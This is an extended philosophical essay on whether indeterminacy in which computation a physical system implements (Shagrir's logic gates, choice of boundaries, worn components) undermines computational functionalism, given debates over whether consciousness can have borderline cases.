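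In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir distinguish *functional* indeterminacy, which concerns how to group physical states into abstract ones, from *interpretative* indeterminacy, which concerns what the abstract states stand for. Their example of the second is a machine that adds. If we read each number *x* in its table as 2 to the power *x*, then 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 2 × 4 = 8, and the adder is a multiplier. Slide rules work this way, since the user adds two lengths but reads the result as a product on the printed scale. The computer whose printouts are happy in English and sad in Shilnge is also a case of interpretative indeterminacy, because its readers disagree only about what the sentences mean.

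Shagrir's AND/OR gate does not quite show that regrouping voltages changes the structure while relabelling them preserves it, because AND and OR turn into each other when we swap 0 and 1. In both tables, the output takes one of the two values only when both inputs have it. That value is high when the cut is at 5 volts and low when the cut is at 2.5 volts. A functionalist could therefore say that both groupings reveal the same pattern.

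Even so, the two groupings can assign the gate different states within that pattern. Suppose one input is low and the other is in the middle range. With the cut at 5 volts, neither input has the special value, but with the cut at 2.5 volts, one of them does. Renaming the values does not remove this difference. If the gate were part of a system whose computation mattered for consciousness, the two groupings could describe the same program in two different states. Functionalists generally think that a program's state affects what the experience is like.

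Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe another gate with three ranges, for which the patterns themselves differ. It outputs high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and middle in every other case. If we group middle with low, the gate computes XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. If we group middle with high, it computes OR. Of the four possible pairs of inputs, XOR gives 1 for two and OR gives 1 for three. Swapping labels can turn three 1s into one but never into two, so it can't turn OR into XOR. The same gate therefore has two structures, and a functionalist who cares only about structure has to take both seriously.

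A finer grouping can also reveal structure that a coarser one hides. Another of their examples is a device whose output voltage is the product of its input voltages. Someone who distinguishes only high from low voltages will describe it as an AND gate, while someone who measures exact voltages can describe it as a multiplier. This difference of grain is less troubling than the choice between XOR and OR, because the AND table follows from the multiplication, whereas neither XOR nor OR follows from the other.

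### One system, two complex automata

Nobody thinks that a single gate is conscious, so the critic has to extend the result to larger systems. A row of Shagrir's AND/OR gates implements a row of ANDs with the cut at 5 volts and a row of ORs with the cut at 2.5. This adds little, because swapping 0 and 1 turns one row into the other. The cut also has to be in the same place for every gate, so we can't get a mixture of ANDs and ORs by moving it partway along the row.

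Shagrir gets the mixture by adding a different gate, S, which outputs high if both inputs are high, low if at least one input is low, and middle otherwise. S computes AND wherever we put the cut. If P is the AND/OR gate, a chain of S, P, S and P computes AND-AND-AND-AND with the cut at 5 volts and AND-OR-AND-OR with the cut at 2.5 volts.

Shagrir does not discuss whether these two computations are isomorphic, that is, whether some renaming would turn one into the other. Swapping 0 and 1 everywhere does not do this, since it turns four ANDs into four ORs rather than into the mixed chain. Swapping them separately on each wire does not do it either. Suppose each gate after the first takes the previous gate's output and one new input, so that the chain has five inputs and 32 possible combinations of them. The chain of four ANDs outputs 1 only when every input is 1. The mixed chain outputs 1 for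 21 combinations, which are all 16 in which the last input is 1 and five of the others. Renaming the inputs only shuffles the combinations, and renaming the output changes 21 to 11, so no renaming can reduce the number to 1.

Shagrir argues that with enough gates of these kinds, an engineer could build a machine that implements two different automata with the same number of gates and the same amount of memory. This works for memory too, because we can group the voltages in the memory cells the same way as those in the wires. He claims only that such machines are compatible with the laws of nature and probably feasible, not that ordinary objects are like this.

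A chain made entirely of S gates, by contrast, implements the same automaton under both cuts, but in a different state under each. If both inputs to an S gate are at 3 volts, its output is in the middle range. With the cut at 5 volts this is 0, 0 → 0, and with the cut at 2.5 volts it is 1, 1 → 1. These are different rows of the AND table, in which 0 and 1 have different roles, so one physical run counts as two different runs of the same program. In *Can a brain possess two minds* (2012), Shagrir argues that Chalmers's theory of implementation allows for the possibility of a physical system with more than one mind, and that this challenges the claim that the right computation is sufficient for a mind.

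Shagrir says that he has no mathematical proof that the construction extends to automata complex enough for a mind, partly because nobody knows which automata those are. Building two particular complex automata into one machine would require a suitable gate at every point where they differ, and wiring that serves both. But the critic needs only one pair of computations that fit together in this way, provided each is sufficient for an experience and the experiences differ. A functionalist who denies that there is any such pair needs to explain why the computations that matter for consciousness should be exempt from an indeterminacy that arises so easily with gates.

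### Boundaries, inputs and outputs

Describing a system as a computer involves other choices besides grouping. Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, identifies three: where the system ends, which of its features are inputs and outputs, and what those inputs and outputs mean.

To illustrate the choice of boundary, Percy imagines a blind person typing on a laptop. The laptop displays a maths problem, and a robot reads the screen, works out the answer and speaks it aloud. For the user, the computation ends with the robot's voice, but one could equally say it ends at the screen. The change from electricity to light at the screen doesn't settle the matter, because the laptop itself may contain fibre optics.

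The laptop and the laptop with the robot are different systems, and each can have a definite computation, so this does not show that one system's computation is indeterminate. But the choice of boundary matters for brains. When Chalmers discusses people whose senses do not work, he moves the boundary inward by counting signals in the optic nerve or the visual cortex as the inputs. The brain with the eyes, the brain without them, and the brain without the optic nerves are all physical systems. If more than one of them implements the right computation, a functionalist has to say whether there is more than one conscious subject.

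Percy illustrates the choice of outputs with a circuit that adds two binary digits. One output gives the units digit of the sum, and the other gives the digit to carry. The units output alone is the XOR of the inputs, the carry output alone is their AND, and together they make an adder. If we hold one input at 1, the units output reverses the other input and the carry output copies it. Percy thinks nothing in the circuit makes any one of these descriptions the correct one. A functionalist can accept them all, since XOR and AND are parts of what the adder does. Having several descriptions is a problem only if performing one of the partial computations is enough for consciousness.

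The same symbols can also have different meanings. The digits 100 mean a hundred in decimal notation and four in binary. Percy treats Shagrir's gates as another case of indeterminate meaning, but Papayannopoulos and colleagues seem right to separate the two, since changing the number base doesn't affect the pattern of causes, while regrouping physical states may. Percy accepts that most computational theories of consciousness can avoid the problem of indeterminate meaning by defining computation without reference to meaning. The exceptions are theories on which a state is conscious because of what it represents, or because another state represents it. If nothing inside the system fixes what its states represent, these theories don't determine whether those states are conscious.

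Percy leaves room for computational theories, since the computation needed for consciousness might be so intricate that hardly anything implements it, however many descriptions we try. Having many parts does not guarantee that an object implements such a computation. A billion identical grains of sand on a flat plane can lie in an astronomical number of arrangements, but each grain can fall to the surface only once, so they cannot form anything like a chain of logic gates. This is a good answer to Searle, whose argument depends on how much is going on in a wall. It is a weaker answer to Shagrir, who designs a system to implement a second computation instead of looking for one in a large object.

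### Noise, thresholds and failing parts

None of the examples so far involves a borderline case. Shagrir's gates can be perfectly reliable, and both tables can fit them exactly. Real components are imperfect, which can make it vague whether a table fits them.

When the gate that Fresco and colleagues describe is new, any cutoff between 0.7 and 1.0 volts for separating low from high voltages gives the same input-output table. But suppose the gate wears out, and its 1.2-volt output falls to 0.95, then 0.85, then 0.75 volts. The next component may respond to 0.85 volts as it would to a high voltage nine times out of ten, and to 0.8 volts six times out of ten, so its response may not settle whether the output is still high. At some point the gate stops computing AND, but it is hard to believe that this happens at an exact voltage.

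The definition of implementation doesn't settle which computation a system implements, because its reliability requirement is vague. If a system had to make the right transition in *all* circumstances, no system would implement any computation. Chalmers's alternative, "most" situations, is unclear for the further reason that there are infinitely many possible situations and no obvious way to weigh them against each other.

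An exact threshold for reliability would be arbitrary, and it would also be unclear whether to apply it to a system's parts or to the whole. Suppose a gate counts as an AND gate if it makes no more than one error in a thousand operations. If a calculation passes through a thousand gates that only just meet this standard, and their errors are independent, it finishes without any error only about 37 per cent of the time. The circuit as a whole therefore falls far short of the standard that each of its gates meets. A functionalist would have to choose which standard decides whether the circuit implements the computation, and nothing in the idea of computation favours either.

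The requirement that parts be independent raises a similar difficulty. Percy observes that no physical system is completely isolated from its surroundings. A grandfather clock's hands respond very slightly to nearby electromagnetic fields and to dust in the air, but we ignore these influences because they are too small to affect how we read the time. Wires inside a computer also influence one another, and engineers use shielding to keep that influence below some threshold. As the shielding deteriorates, the parts gradually become less independent.

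When a component fails completely, by contrast, it remains definite which automaton the system implements. If one gate in a large circuit breaks and always outputs 0 from then on, the circuit no longer implements the original automaton, since some of the rules are now false of it, but it definitely implements a slightly different one. If consciousness required one exact automaton, the death of a single neuron could end it. Functionalists avoid this result by saying that any automaton in a family of similar ones will do. But we can imagine the neurons failing one at a time, each failure producing a new automaton, until the brain implements one that is plainly outside the family. At each stage there is a definite fact about which automaton the brain implements, but there may be no definite fact about whether that automaton belongs to the family.

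Vagueness can therefore arise both in whether a system implements a computation and in which computations count. Removing one kind of vagueness does not remove the other. Even if a functionalist named a single automaton and listed all its rules, a physical system could follow those rules more or less reliably.

### Which version of the argument each kind supports

| Source of indeterminacy | What it produces | Version it supports |
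|---|---|---|
| Putnam's mappings, without restrictions | Every system definitely implements every automaton without inputs | Plurality, in an extreme form |
| Relabelling 0 and 1 | One pattern with two names | Neither, unless what a state represents matters for consciousness |
| Regrouping physical states | Two patterns, or one pattern in two different states | Plurality |
| Choice of boundary | Several overlapping systems | Plurality of subjects |
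| Choice of inputs and outputs | Usually, parts of one larger computation | Plurality, if a part is enough for consciousness |
| Noise, wear and weak independence | Borderline cases of implementation | Vagueness |
| Gradual loss of parts | Definite automata at the edge of the right kind | Vagueness |

The vagueness version of the argument is easier to support than the plurality version. It requires only a possible system that is just unreliable enough to be a borderline case of implementing a computation, and almost any machine could become one by wearing out. The plurality version requires a system that implements two computations that both matter for experience. So far, the only support for this is constructions from logic gates and an argument that they would scale up.

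A reply to one version may not answer the other. If some principle singled out one grouping of voltages as correct, regrouping would no longer produce rival computations, but a worn gate would still be a borderline case under that grouping. Philosophers disagree about whether there is such a principle. Shagrir thinks that what a system's states represent can determine which grouping is correct, while *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* treats such content as only a gloss. Hemmo and Shenker think that physics can determine the correct grouping only if mental states are identical with physical ones. An exact standard of reliability would remove the borderline cases caused by noise, but Shagrir's chain of gates would meet that standard under both groupings.

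## Must there always be a definite fact about whether something is conscious?

People who accept the determinacy premise often start by comparing consciousness to a light. In the usual version, given in a review of Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, the light may be dim in some creatures, but a dim light is still definitely a light. The philosopher Colin McGinn, whose version Chin discusses, contrasts consciousness with life. We can picture life emerging from lifeless matter by small steps, with bacteria somewhere in the middle, but McGinn thinks consciousness must have come on suddenly, like a light, however narrow the first shaft was.

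Whether a creature is conscious is a separate question from how intense its experience is. Searle described consciousness as an on/off switch attached to a dimmer: a creature either is conscious or isn't, but conscious creatures can be more or less so. Simon also allows degrees of intensity but denies that "this creature is conscious" can be true to a degree. Chin criticizes McGinn for treating "consciousness has no borderline cases" and "consciousness is not a matter of degree" as the same claim. Searle accepts the first and rejects the second, and someone could equally reject the first and accept the second.

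Consciousness may have borderline cases even though faint consciousness still counts as consciousness. A single penny is enough to count as having money, yet Schwitzgebel notes that there are probably borderline cases of having money, such as when a person's last dollar is on its way to a creditor. A word that applies as soon as there is *any* of something can still be vague if there can be no definite fact about whether there is any. The dispute is over whether that can happen with experience, and the comparison with a light assumes that it can't.

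Having only a little experience is different from being a borderline case of consciousness, but the two are easy to confuse. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's blog post *On the Apparent Inconceivability of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), one reader described having eye surgery under local anaesthetic. The reader remembered hearing the surgeon and the anaesthetist talk but not what they said, and considered this patchy state borderline, as a man with a few hairs may be borderline bald. Schwitzgebel replied that anyone who definitely has some experience, even a little, is definitely conscious in the relevant sense. He suggested that the reader might be using "conscious creature" to mean something that has *enough* experience. What counts as enough may well be vague, but the determinacy premise is about whether there is any experience at all.

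### "Either it is conscious or it isn't"

Defenders of the premise often say that a creature must be either conscious or not conscious. Chalmers says this about mice, and Papineau describes the intuition in similar words without endorsing it. The philosopher Geoffrey Hall objects that this proves nothing specific to consciousness, because in classical logic "P or not P" is true whatever P is. For example, a man with thinning hair is either bald or not bald, even though "bald" is a vague word.

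Some theories of vagueness abandon classical logic and deny that a borderline bald man is either bald or not bald. Someone who holds such a theory could treat the claim that every creature is either conscious or not as evidence that consciousness is precise. But they would need a separate reason to believe that claim, because their logic doesn't guarantee it.

The argument needs the stronger claim that every creature is *determinately* conscious or *determinately* not conscious, which isn't a truth of logic and so needs support. McGinn's support is that we cannot imagine being a creature for which the matter is unsettled. Chin points out that McGinn does not usually trust this sort of evidence. We also can't conceive of how a brain could physically produce experience, but McGinn denies that this shows experience is non-physical. McGinn even allows that a theory of mind might contradict the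 all-or-nothing intuition, as long as it offers some explanation of why we have it.

### Antony's test for vague concepts

In his 2006 paper *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness*, Antony tried to support the intuition by asking what it takes to understand a vague concept. Anyone who understands "red" or "child" knows roughly where its borderline cases are and can't take seriously the idea that they might be somewhere else entirely. Black could not turn out to be a borderline shade of red, nor a 70-year-old a borderline child. But with "conscious creature", almost anything seems possible. We can suppose with Descartes that only humans are conscious, or that the boundary lies near fish, or that everything is conscious. Antony took this to suggest that the concept isn't vague.

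Chin replies that Antony never explains why a vague concept's borderline cases have to fall within a familiar region. Another explanation for the wide range of possibilities is that we expect science to tell us more about which creatures are conscious, so we keep an open mind about where the boundary is.

Antony gave a longer argument in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague*, setting out four conditions for conceiving of borderline cases and arguing that "conscious state" fails some of them. Chin concentrates on Antony's condition that every vague concept requires common features that clearly belong to all the cases in a series, including the borderline ones and those where the concept doesn't apply. For example, to conceive of a borderline bald man, we think of bald, borderline and non-bald men as all having a head and some quantity of hair, and we imagine the quantity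 changing gradually from one man to the next.

He then asks which features could play this part for conscious states. Having a felt quality, or belonging to a subject's point of view, implies consciousness, so we can't coherently attribute either feature to the nonconscious states at the far end of the series. Patterns of neural activity and functional roles don't imply consciousness, but Antony argues that they aren't part of our ordinary concept of consciousness, which is neutral between materialism, dualism and idealism (the view that reality is fundamentally mental). Philosophers could hardly have debated whether consciousness is physical if the concept had settled the question. Duration and intensity can't play this part either, since a brief, faint surge of consciousness is still consciousness. Antony extends the result to creatures on the ground that a creature is conscious if and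 only if it can have conscious states.

Antony admits that this isn't conclusive, because somebody might find a feature he has overlooked. Simon, who agrees with Antony's conclusion, thinks the argument has more serious problems. The condition as Antony states it is too easy to meet, because conscious, borderline and nonconscious states all have existence in common. Antony seems to intend something stronger, that differences along some dimension must *explain* why one case is clear and another borderline. But Simon cites the philosopher Berit Brogaard's argument that even "bald" would then not count as vague.

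Simon also regards the claim that our concept of consciousness has no physical or functional content as speculation about human psychology. Perhaps the concept requires a conscious being to have a certain functional complexity, even if complexity alone isn't enough. In that case, complexity could vary along the series as hair does.

Chin objects to the appeal to neutrality. A dualist can accept brain activity as a common feature of conscious states without becoming a materialist. Functional features are even more neutral because, as Putnam pointed out, a body together with a soul could satisfy a functional description.

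This meets the condition as Antony states it, but perhaps not the stronger one. In a series of brains with less and less activity, all the brains have some activity in common, but a dualist can suppose that consciousness stops abruptly at one of them. So the series changes gradually, but it doesn't give us a conception of a brain that is borderline conscious.

Chin argues in the opposite direction: we commonly judge that octopuses, fish and frogs are borderline conscious, so a theory of concepts that makes those judgements unintelligible is probably mistaken. This may be a good defence of the judgements, but it does little to undermine the determinacy premise. Chin calls a creature borderline when we can't give a verdict on it, and leaves open whether there is a fact that we are missing. A defender of the premise can accept that fish are borderline in this sense and say that we don't know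 whether they are conscious.

### Simon's argument from zombies

Simon keeps Antony's idea that vagueness must be something that competent speakers can be sensitive to, but drops the requirement of common features. The argument has five steps:

1. Every borderline case of every predicate has a *positive characterisation*, a description that shows a sufficiently competent speaker what makes the case borderline.
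2. Zombies are conceivable.
3. Therefore no physical or functional description is a positive characterisation of a borderline case of "phenomenally conscious".
4. No other description is one either.
5. Therefore "phenomenally conscious" has no borderline cases.

Simon illustrates the first step with Al, a man who is 5 feet 10 inches tall in a room of ordinary-sized European men. Anyone who knows this and fully understands "tall" can see why Al is a borderline case. The description "borderline case of 'tall'" also implies that he is one, but doesn't show why. Simon thinks the difference comes from the norms for using vague words. Part of understanding "tall" is knowing how to respond to someone of Al's height, perhaps by withholding judgement, and this norm is part of what *makes* him a borderline case. That would explain why ordinary speakers notice vagueness in "tall", while nobody would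 notice the indeterminacy that Kripke alleged in "plus".

A zombie, in the second step, is a creature physically identical to a conscious person but without any experience. Chalmers argued that because zombies are conceivable, materialism is false, and many materialists reply that something can be conceivable without being possible. That reply doesn't work against Simon, who needs only the claim that we can't know by reasoning alone, even from a complete physical description of the world, that anyone in it is conscious. Some materialists, including Papineau, accept this claim and try to explain why it is true.

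Suppose the third step were false, and "its brain broadcasts information to about half of its systems" were a positive characterisation of borderline consciousness. Then someone who knew that a creature fit this description, and knew all the norms for using "conscious", could work out that the creature was borderline conscious and therefore not determinately a zombie. They would have shown, from a physical fact and the norms for using a word, that not everything is determinately a zombie. Simon thinks the reasons to believe that zombies are conceivable are also reasons to believe that nobody could do this.

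This rules out most of the examples philosophers have offered. As long as we describe them in physical and functional terms, it rules out a slug, a series of patients in ever deeper vegetative states, and a brain whose neurons drift apart while still exchanging signals.

For the fourth step, Simon considers descriptions that mention experience. One candidate is a creature that definitely feels either pain or nothing, though it is vague which. But this raises the same problem again, because it requires a positive characterisation of borderline pain. Other candidates include falling asleep gradually, and Tye's example of a person with headphones who hears quieter and quieter sounds until they are unsure whether they heard anything. Simon replies that each of these is consistent with a sharp cut-off that we can't detect. He has no general principle that rules out every description of this sort,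 so the step depends on the failure of the candidates suggested so far.

Functionalists who think that "conscious" *means* something functional will resist the argument by denying that zombies are conceivable. Those who think that science discovers what consciousness is, as it discovered that water is H₂O, are more likely to reject the first step. Suppose consciousness turned out to be neural oscillation at roughly 40 cycles per second. A brain at the edge of "roughly 40" would be borderline conscious, and the discovery would explain why. Simon answers that this explanation comes from the logic of the identity, not from the norms for using "conscious". That seems correct, but it is not obvious why every borderline case must be explained by the norms for using a word.

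Simon also allows an exception based on Russellian monism, the view that physics describes only the structure and behaviour of matter and that consciousness depends on matter's intrinsic nature. If this view is true, we may one day acquire concepts of that intrinsic nature that let us describe borderline cases of consciousness. "Conscious" would then turn out to have been vague all along.

Even if the argument succeeds, it rules out only vagueness. Simon leaves open whether "conscious" could be indeterminate in other ways, such as through quantum indeterminacy or radical indeterminacy about what our words refer to. The determinacy premise rules out every kind of indeterminacy, so it is stronger than the claim Simon defends.

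### Vagueness about vagueness

Hall's main objection to Antony and Simon concerns what we can know about borderline cases. It brings together two assumptions:

- **Access:** if a case is borderline, someone could know that it is borderline.
- **Ignorance:** if it is borderline whether something is so, nobody could know that it is so, or that it isn't.

Each sounds reasonable alone, but together they make it impossible for vagueness itself to be vague. Take a girl called Ann, and suppose it is borderline whether she is a borderline case of "child". The contradiction comes in five steps:

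1. By Ignorance, nobody could know that Ann is a borderline child, and nobody could know that she isn't.
2. By Access, if she were a borderline child, someone could know it.
3. So she isn't a borderline child.
4. By Access again, someone could know that it is borderline whether Ann is a borderline child. That person could follow the reasoning so far and come to know that she isn't one.
5. This contradicts the first step.

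So there could be nobody like Ann, but such people surely exist. If they didn't, each of us would have gone from being a definite child to a borderline one on some exact day, which is as hard to believe as childhood ending on an exact day. Chin treats this higher-order vagueness as a general feature of vague terms and suggests that insects may be borderline cases of being borderline conscious.

Ignorance is hard to give up, because being unable to know the answer is much of what makes a case borderline. Access is therefore more likely to be the mistake. Simon comes close to asserting Access by saying that a positive characterisation puts competent speakers in a position to see why a case is borderline, but is more careful in the details. Competent speakers can disagree about whether "water" names a particular substance or anything watery, and therefore about which mixtures are borderline.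 Being competent with a word requires following its norms, which speakers can do without knowing what those norms are.

This may answer the objection for ordinary speakers, but it is less clear that it does so for ideal ones. Simon says that a speaker who knew all the norms, and knew that they applied only to borderline cases, could know which cases were borderline. Access would then hold for that speaker. If borderline status prevents even an ideal speaker from knowing the answer, the contradiction remains.

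Simon could instead require positive characterisations only for *clear* borderline cases. Ann is not a clear borderline child, so the contradiction would disappear. But the argument would then show only that nothing is clearly borderline conscious. A defender of the determinacy premise also has to rule out the possibility that "conscious" has borderline cases, none of them clear, though it would be strange for a word to work that way.

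Hall's objection seems weaker against Antony. We can understand "bald" if we can conceive of *some* borderline bald men, which doesn't require being able to recognise all of them. The objection applies to Antony only if Antony's test requires that we can identify every borderline case.

### What would a borderline case be like?

Schwitzgebel has a different explanation for why borderline consciousness seems inconceivable, although he once felt the difficulty himself. In *One reason I'm worried about my concept* (2009), he wrote that he could picture a man going bald, or a bottle hanging half out of a backpack, but couldn't understand how it could be vague whether a being has experience. He was equally reluctant to believe in a sharp line between our conscious and non-conscious ancestors.

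By 2021 Schwitzgebel had concluded that borderline consciousness is hard to conceive of because of how we try to imagine it. To conceive of a borderline conscious snail, we try to imagine what it is like to be the snail. If we succeed, we have imagined a definite experience, and if we imagine no experience, we have imagined a nonconscious snail, so neither is a borderline case. By definition, there is nothing it is determinately like to be in a borderline state, so this approach would fail whether or not such states exist. Schwitzgebel compares it to looking for borderline bald people through a filter that shows only people who are definitely bald.

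Antony had considered a similar objection, that we can't imagine borderline conscious states because we can't introspect them. He replied that a failure of introspection doesn't show that the boundary is vague, and repeated that imagining the boundary means imagining what the states there are like. Schwitzgebel accepts the first point, since he believes in borderline consciousness because the physical basis of consciousness is gradual. He thinks the second point just repeats the impossible demand to imagine what borderline states are like. This seems right, because if we would fail to imagine borderline states even if they existed, our failure is no evidence that they don't.

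The reply works less well against Simon, who never asks what a borderline case is like. He would accept a physical description if it showed a competent speaker why the case was borderline. Schwitzgebel answers that we may not be fully competent with the concept of consciousness, because we have learned it only from clear cases. If we knew that global workspace theory was true, and which workspaces were clearly large enough for consciousness and which were clearly too small, we could study those in between. He expects that borderline consciousness would then gradually stop seeming strange.

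Another difference between "conscious" and "bald" is that conscious states are hard to rank by how close they are to the boundary. Two men can both be definitely bald although one has slightly more hair and so is nearer the boundary. A vivid pain and a faint itch differ in intensity, but neither seems closer to not being an experience at all. This difference doesn't depend on imagining anything from the inside.

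Schwitzgebel answers that some vague words don't rank their clear cases either. Cars, buses and bicycles all seem to be vehicles equally, but a motor home without its wheels is a borderline vehicle, as is a piece of cardboard that someone uses as a sled. It might also be possible to rank experiences, with the less vivid or less widely broadcast ones nearer the boundary, though he prefers not to rely on this. The vehicle example is enough to show that a word can be vague even if its clear cases can't be ranked.

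### Whether there is experience and what it is like

These arguments are all about whether a system has any experience. Simon limits the conclusion further, to whether it has any *at a particular moment*, and accepts that it can be indeterminate whether someone was conscious for most of an hour. The plurality version usually needs a stronger premise, that there is always a definite fact about what the experience is like, and none of these arguments establishes it.

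Simon's method produces borderline cases even when we apply it to kinds of experience. We can point to a shade between orange and red, and anyone who sees it can tell why "orange" neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Someone in a bittersweet mood may see why "happy" is not quite the right word. So if we replaced "conscious" with "happy" in Simon's argument, the fourth step would fail, because we could characterise a borderline case positively by describing the experience itself.

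As with pains and tickles, the vagueness here may lie only in our words, so the example is compatible with the stronger premise but doesn't support it.

It can also be unclear which thing is conscious. A person has no precise edges, so many slightly different collections of atoms are equally good candidates for being David Chalmers. The philosopher Brian Weatherson used this to argue that "phenomenally conscious" must be vague, since Chalmers is definitely conscious. Simon answers that it is enough for every candidate to count as conscious, and that this doesn't imply there are many conscious beings, just as it doesn't imply there are many Chalmerses. If Simon is right, it can be definite that there is experience even when it is indefinite which collection of atoms has it.

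### Certainty in one's own case

The determinacy premise probably appeals to us partly because of our own experience. A person with toothache has no doubt that they are having an experience, and it is hard to see how there could be no fact about it. But vague words also have clear cases. A man with thick hair can be just as sure that he isn't bald, and his certainty doesn't show that there is a definite fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

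To examine our experience and judge that it is definite, we probably need to be definitely conscious already. Our own case would therefore always seem clear to us, even if there were many borderline cases elsewhere. Schwitzgebel suggests that borderline states might be rare, confined to other animals, or of a kind that introspection tends to miss. Tye's listener doesn't help settle the matter, because they would be equally unsure whether they had heard the faintest sounds if there was a sharp cut-off they couldn't detect or if there was no fact about where their experience stopped.

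First-person certainty might be more useful in the plurality version of the argument. The vagueness version concerns unusual systems, such as a worn-out machine, about which our own experience is poor evidence. But suppose that the brain of an ordinary, wide-awake person met the conditions for two computations, one sufficient for toothache and the other for a pleasant warmth. If that person has toothache, they can reasonably insist that there is a definite fact about which of the two they feel. They can't tell by introspection, though, whether the pleasant warmth is also occurring in the same brain, in another subject.

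## What follows if consciousness can be indeterminate?

A functionalist can accept that the argument is valid and that implementation has borderline cases, but reject the premise that consciousness is always determinate. A worn-out machine that only half meets the conditions for implementing the right computation would then be borderline conscious. This is consistent with the functionalist's claim that being conscious just is implementing that computation.

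To make this reply convincing, the functionalist needs a positive reason to think that consciousness has borderline cases, not just objections to the arguments for the premise.

### Four possible answers

Schwitzgebel finds such a reason in the question of which things are conscious. Are frogs? Garden snails, sea sponges, computers? Whatever the details, the answer must take one of four forms:

- Nothing is conscious.
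- Everything is conscious.
- There is a sharp boundary, so that one species of toad might have just enough of what it takes while a nearly identical species does not.
- There are borderline cases.

He argues that anyone who accepts a mainstream naturalistic theory of consciousness should reject the first three answers and accept borderline cases.

He argues that most versions of panpsychism, the view that everything is conscious, don't avoid the problem, though he doesn't dismiss the view merely for being strange. Suppose every electron is conscious. Is every pair of electrons a further conscious thing, and every scattered collection of particles in the universe? If so, each particle in a person's body belongs to something like 10 to the power of 10⁷⁹ conscious systems. Most panpsychists would rather say that only some collections are conscious, but then the boundary between those and the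 rest must be either sharp or vague.

People who think that nothing is conscious face a similar question. Schwitzgebel asks them to consider "quasi-consciousness", his name for whatever scientifically respectable property is present in the standard examples of experience, such as felt pain, and missing from the standard examples of non-experience. Some things have this property and others don't, so its boundary is also either sharp or vague.

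### The case against a sharp boundary

The proposed physical grounds of consciousness come in degrees, but a gradual cause can have a sudden effect. A wooden beam, for example, bends a little more under each added weight and then snaps. Perhaps consciousness also begins suddenly, once a brain's workspace reaches a certain size.

Schwitzgebel points out that even freezing takes time. Anyone who thinks borderline consciousness is impossible, even for an instant, must hold that consciousness has a sharper boundary than the brain processes that produce it.

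When water freezes, many of its properties change at once. If consciousness began in the same way, many abilities and brain measurements should change together whenever it began. Waking up is a sudden change of this kind, but people often have experiences while they are still asleep, so consciousness often begins before it. Schwitzgebel finds no general pattern of sudden, simultaneous change in anaesthesia, in fetal development or across the animal kingdom. A defender of the sharp boundary could reply that consciousness switches on while almost nothing else changes. But then consciousness would make almost no difference to what we do, and we could learn little from the usual evidence about when it begins.

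The philosophers Sebastián and Martínez have tried to show how a tiny physical change could extinguish a vivid experience. Let *H* be the vividness of an experience, and let *L* correspond to the number of active neurons. Suppose that vividness changes over time according to the equation

d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵.

While *L* is above −¼, vividness can settle at a level above about 0.7. Once *L* drops below −¼, vividness can settle only at zero, so it falls towards zero. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, objects that we have no reason to think experience follows an equation like this, and that vividness still passes through all the values in between. Although the stable levels change suddenly under this equation, vividness gets ever closer to zero without reaching it in any finite time, so there is no moment at which experience stops.

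A different defence is that the sharp boundary separates no experience from the smallest possible amount of it. Imagine the visual field shrinking to a single grey dot, which then disappears. We shouldn't expect the loss of one dot to affect behaviour, so the lack of dramatic changes is no longer a problem. But it is hard to find an animal that would have only the dot. A lizard has good eyesight, so if it has any visual experience, it presumably has a good deal. The same goes for ants and snails. Schwitzgebel concludes that we would have to look among very simple systems, perhaps as simple as a thermostat, which brings us close to panpsychism.

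These objections seem strong against a functionalist who wants a sharp boundary, but weaker against a critic of functionalism, who can still deny that there are borderline cases by rejecting the naturalistic theories that Schwitzgebel assumes. Goff (2014) does this in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism*. Property dualists think that experience is a non-physical property of physical things. Goff argues that if they also think vagueness exists only in language, they must hold that it is never vague whether something is conscious, and that they should accept panpsychism.

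Defenders of functionalism need only show that a functionalist can reasonably accept borderline consciousness, even if Goff remains unconvinced. Geoffrey Hall argues that a functionalist can, because vagueness fits our best theories of consciousness and doesn't require us to reject any data. Neither our certainty about our own pain nor the truth of "it is conscious or it isn't" counts against vagueness. It would count against vagueness if someone observed that every creature whose consciousness is in doubt is definitely conscious or definitely not, but nobody has. A critic may insist that the feeling that experience must be all-or-nothing is also a datum, but it is a datum about us, and our failed attempts to imagine borderline states from the inside could explain it.

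### A half-lit workspace

Schwitzgebel gives a more concrete picture of borderline consciousness in his 2026 essay *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*. He starts with the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's version of global workspace theory. Suppose a car horn sounds faintly in the distance while someone is absorbed in a book. Their auditory system registers the horn, but they don't attend to it and, according to the theory, don't consciously hear it. If they do attend to it, the information "ignites", becoming widely available in the brain, and they consciously hear the horn.

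In Dehaene's version, ignition in the human brain is nearly always complete or absent, which would explain why our experiences seem so definite. Schwitzgebel sees no reason an artificial system must work this way. An engineer could build a robot that sends some information to the parts that control walking and other information to those that control speech, with only a limited connection between the two. Information might then ignite only halfway, in which case there would be no fact about whether the robot is conscious of it.

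This can happen even if the robot follows its program perfectly and each subsystem either definitely receives the information or definitely doesn't, because it is vague how many subsystems are enough.

If Schwitzgebel is right, human experience is definite because of how our brains happen to work, not because consciousness must be definite. He compares the human workspace to a basketball hoop, whose construction usually makes it clear whether a ball has gone through. He also suspects that indeterminacy is common in people, and that introspection and memory make experiences seem more definite than they were. This is speculative, but it weakens the inference that all experience must be definite because ours seems to be.

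### Papineau's two candidates for pain

In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, Papineau locates the indeterminacy in our concepts. He imagines that scientists have found a physical property, P, that is present whenever people report pain and absent whenever they deny it. The causal organisation that P produces in a human brain is a structural property, S. P and S always occur together in people, so we cannot find out by studying people whether pain is P or S.

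We can't find out whether S is enough for pain by testing something that has S without P. Papineau imagines a "silicon doppelganger", a being with our organisation but different chemistry. If we pricked it with a pin, it would say it was in pain whether or not it felt anything, because its organisation guarantees that answer. We could trust its report only if we already knew that S was enough for pain.

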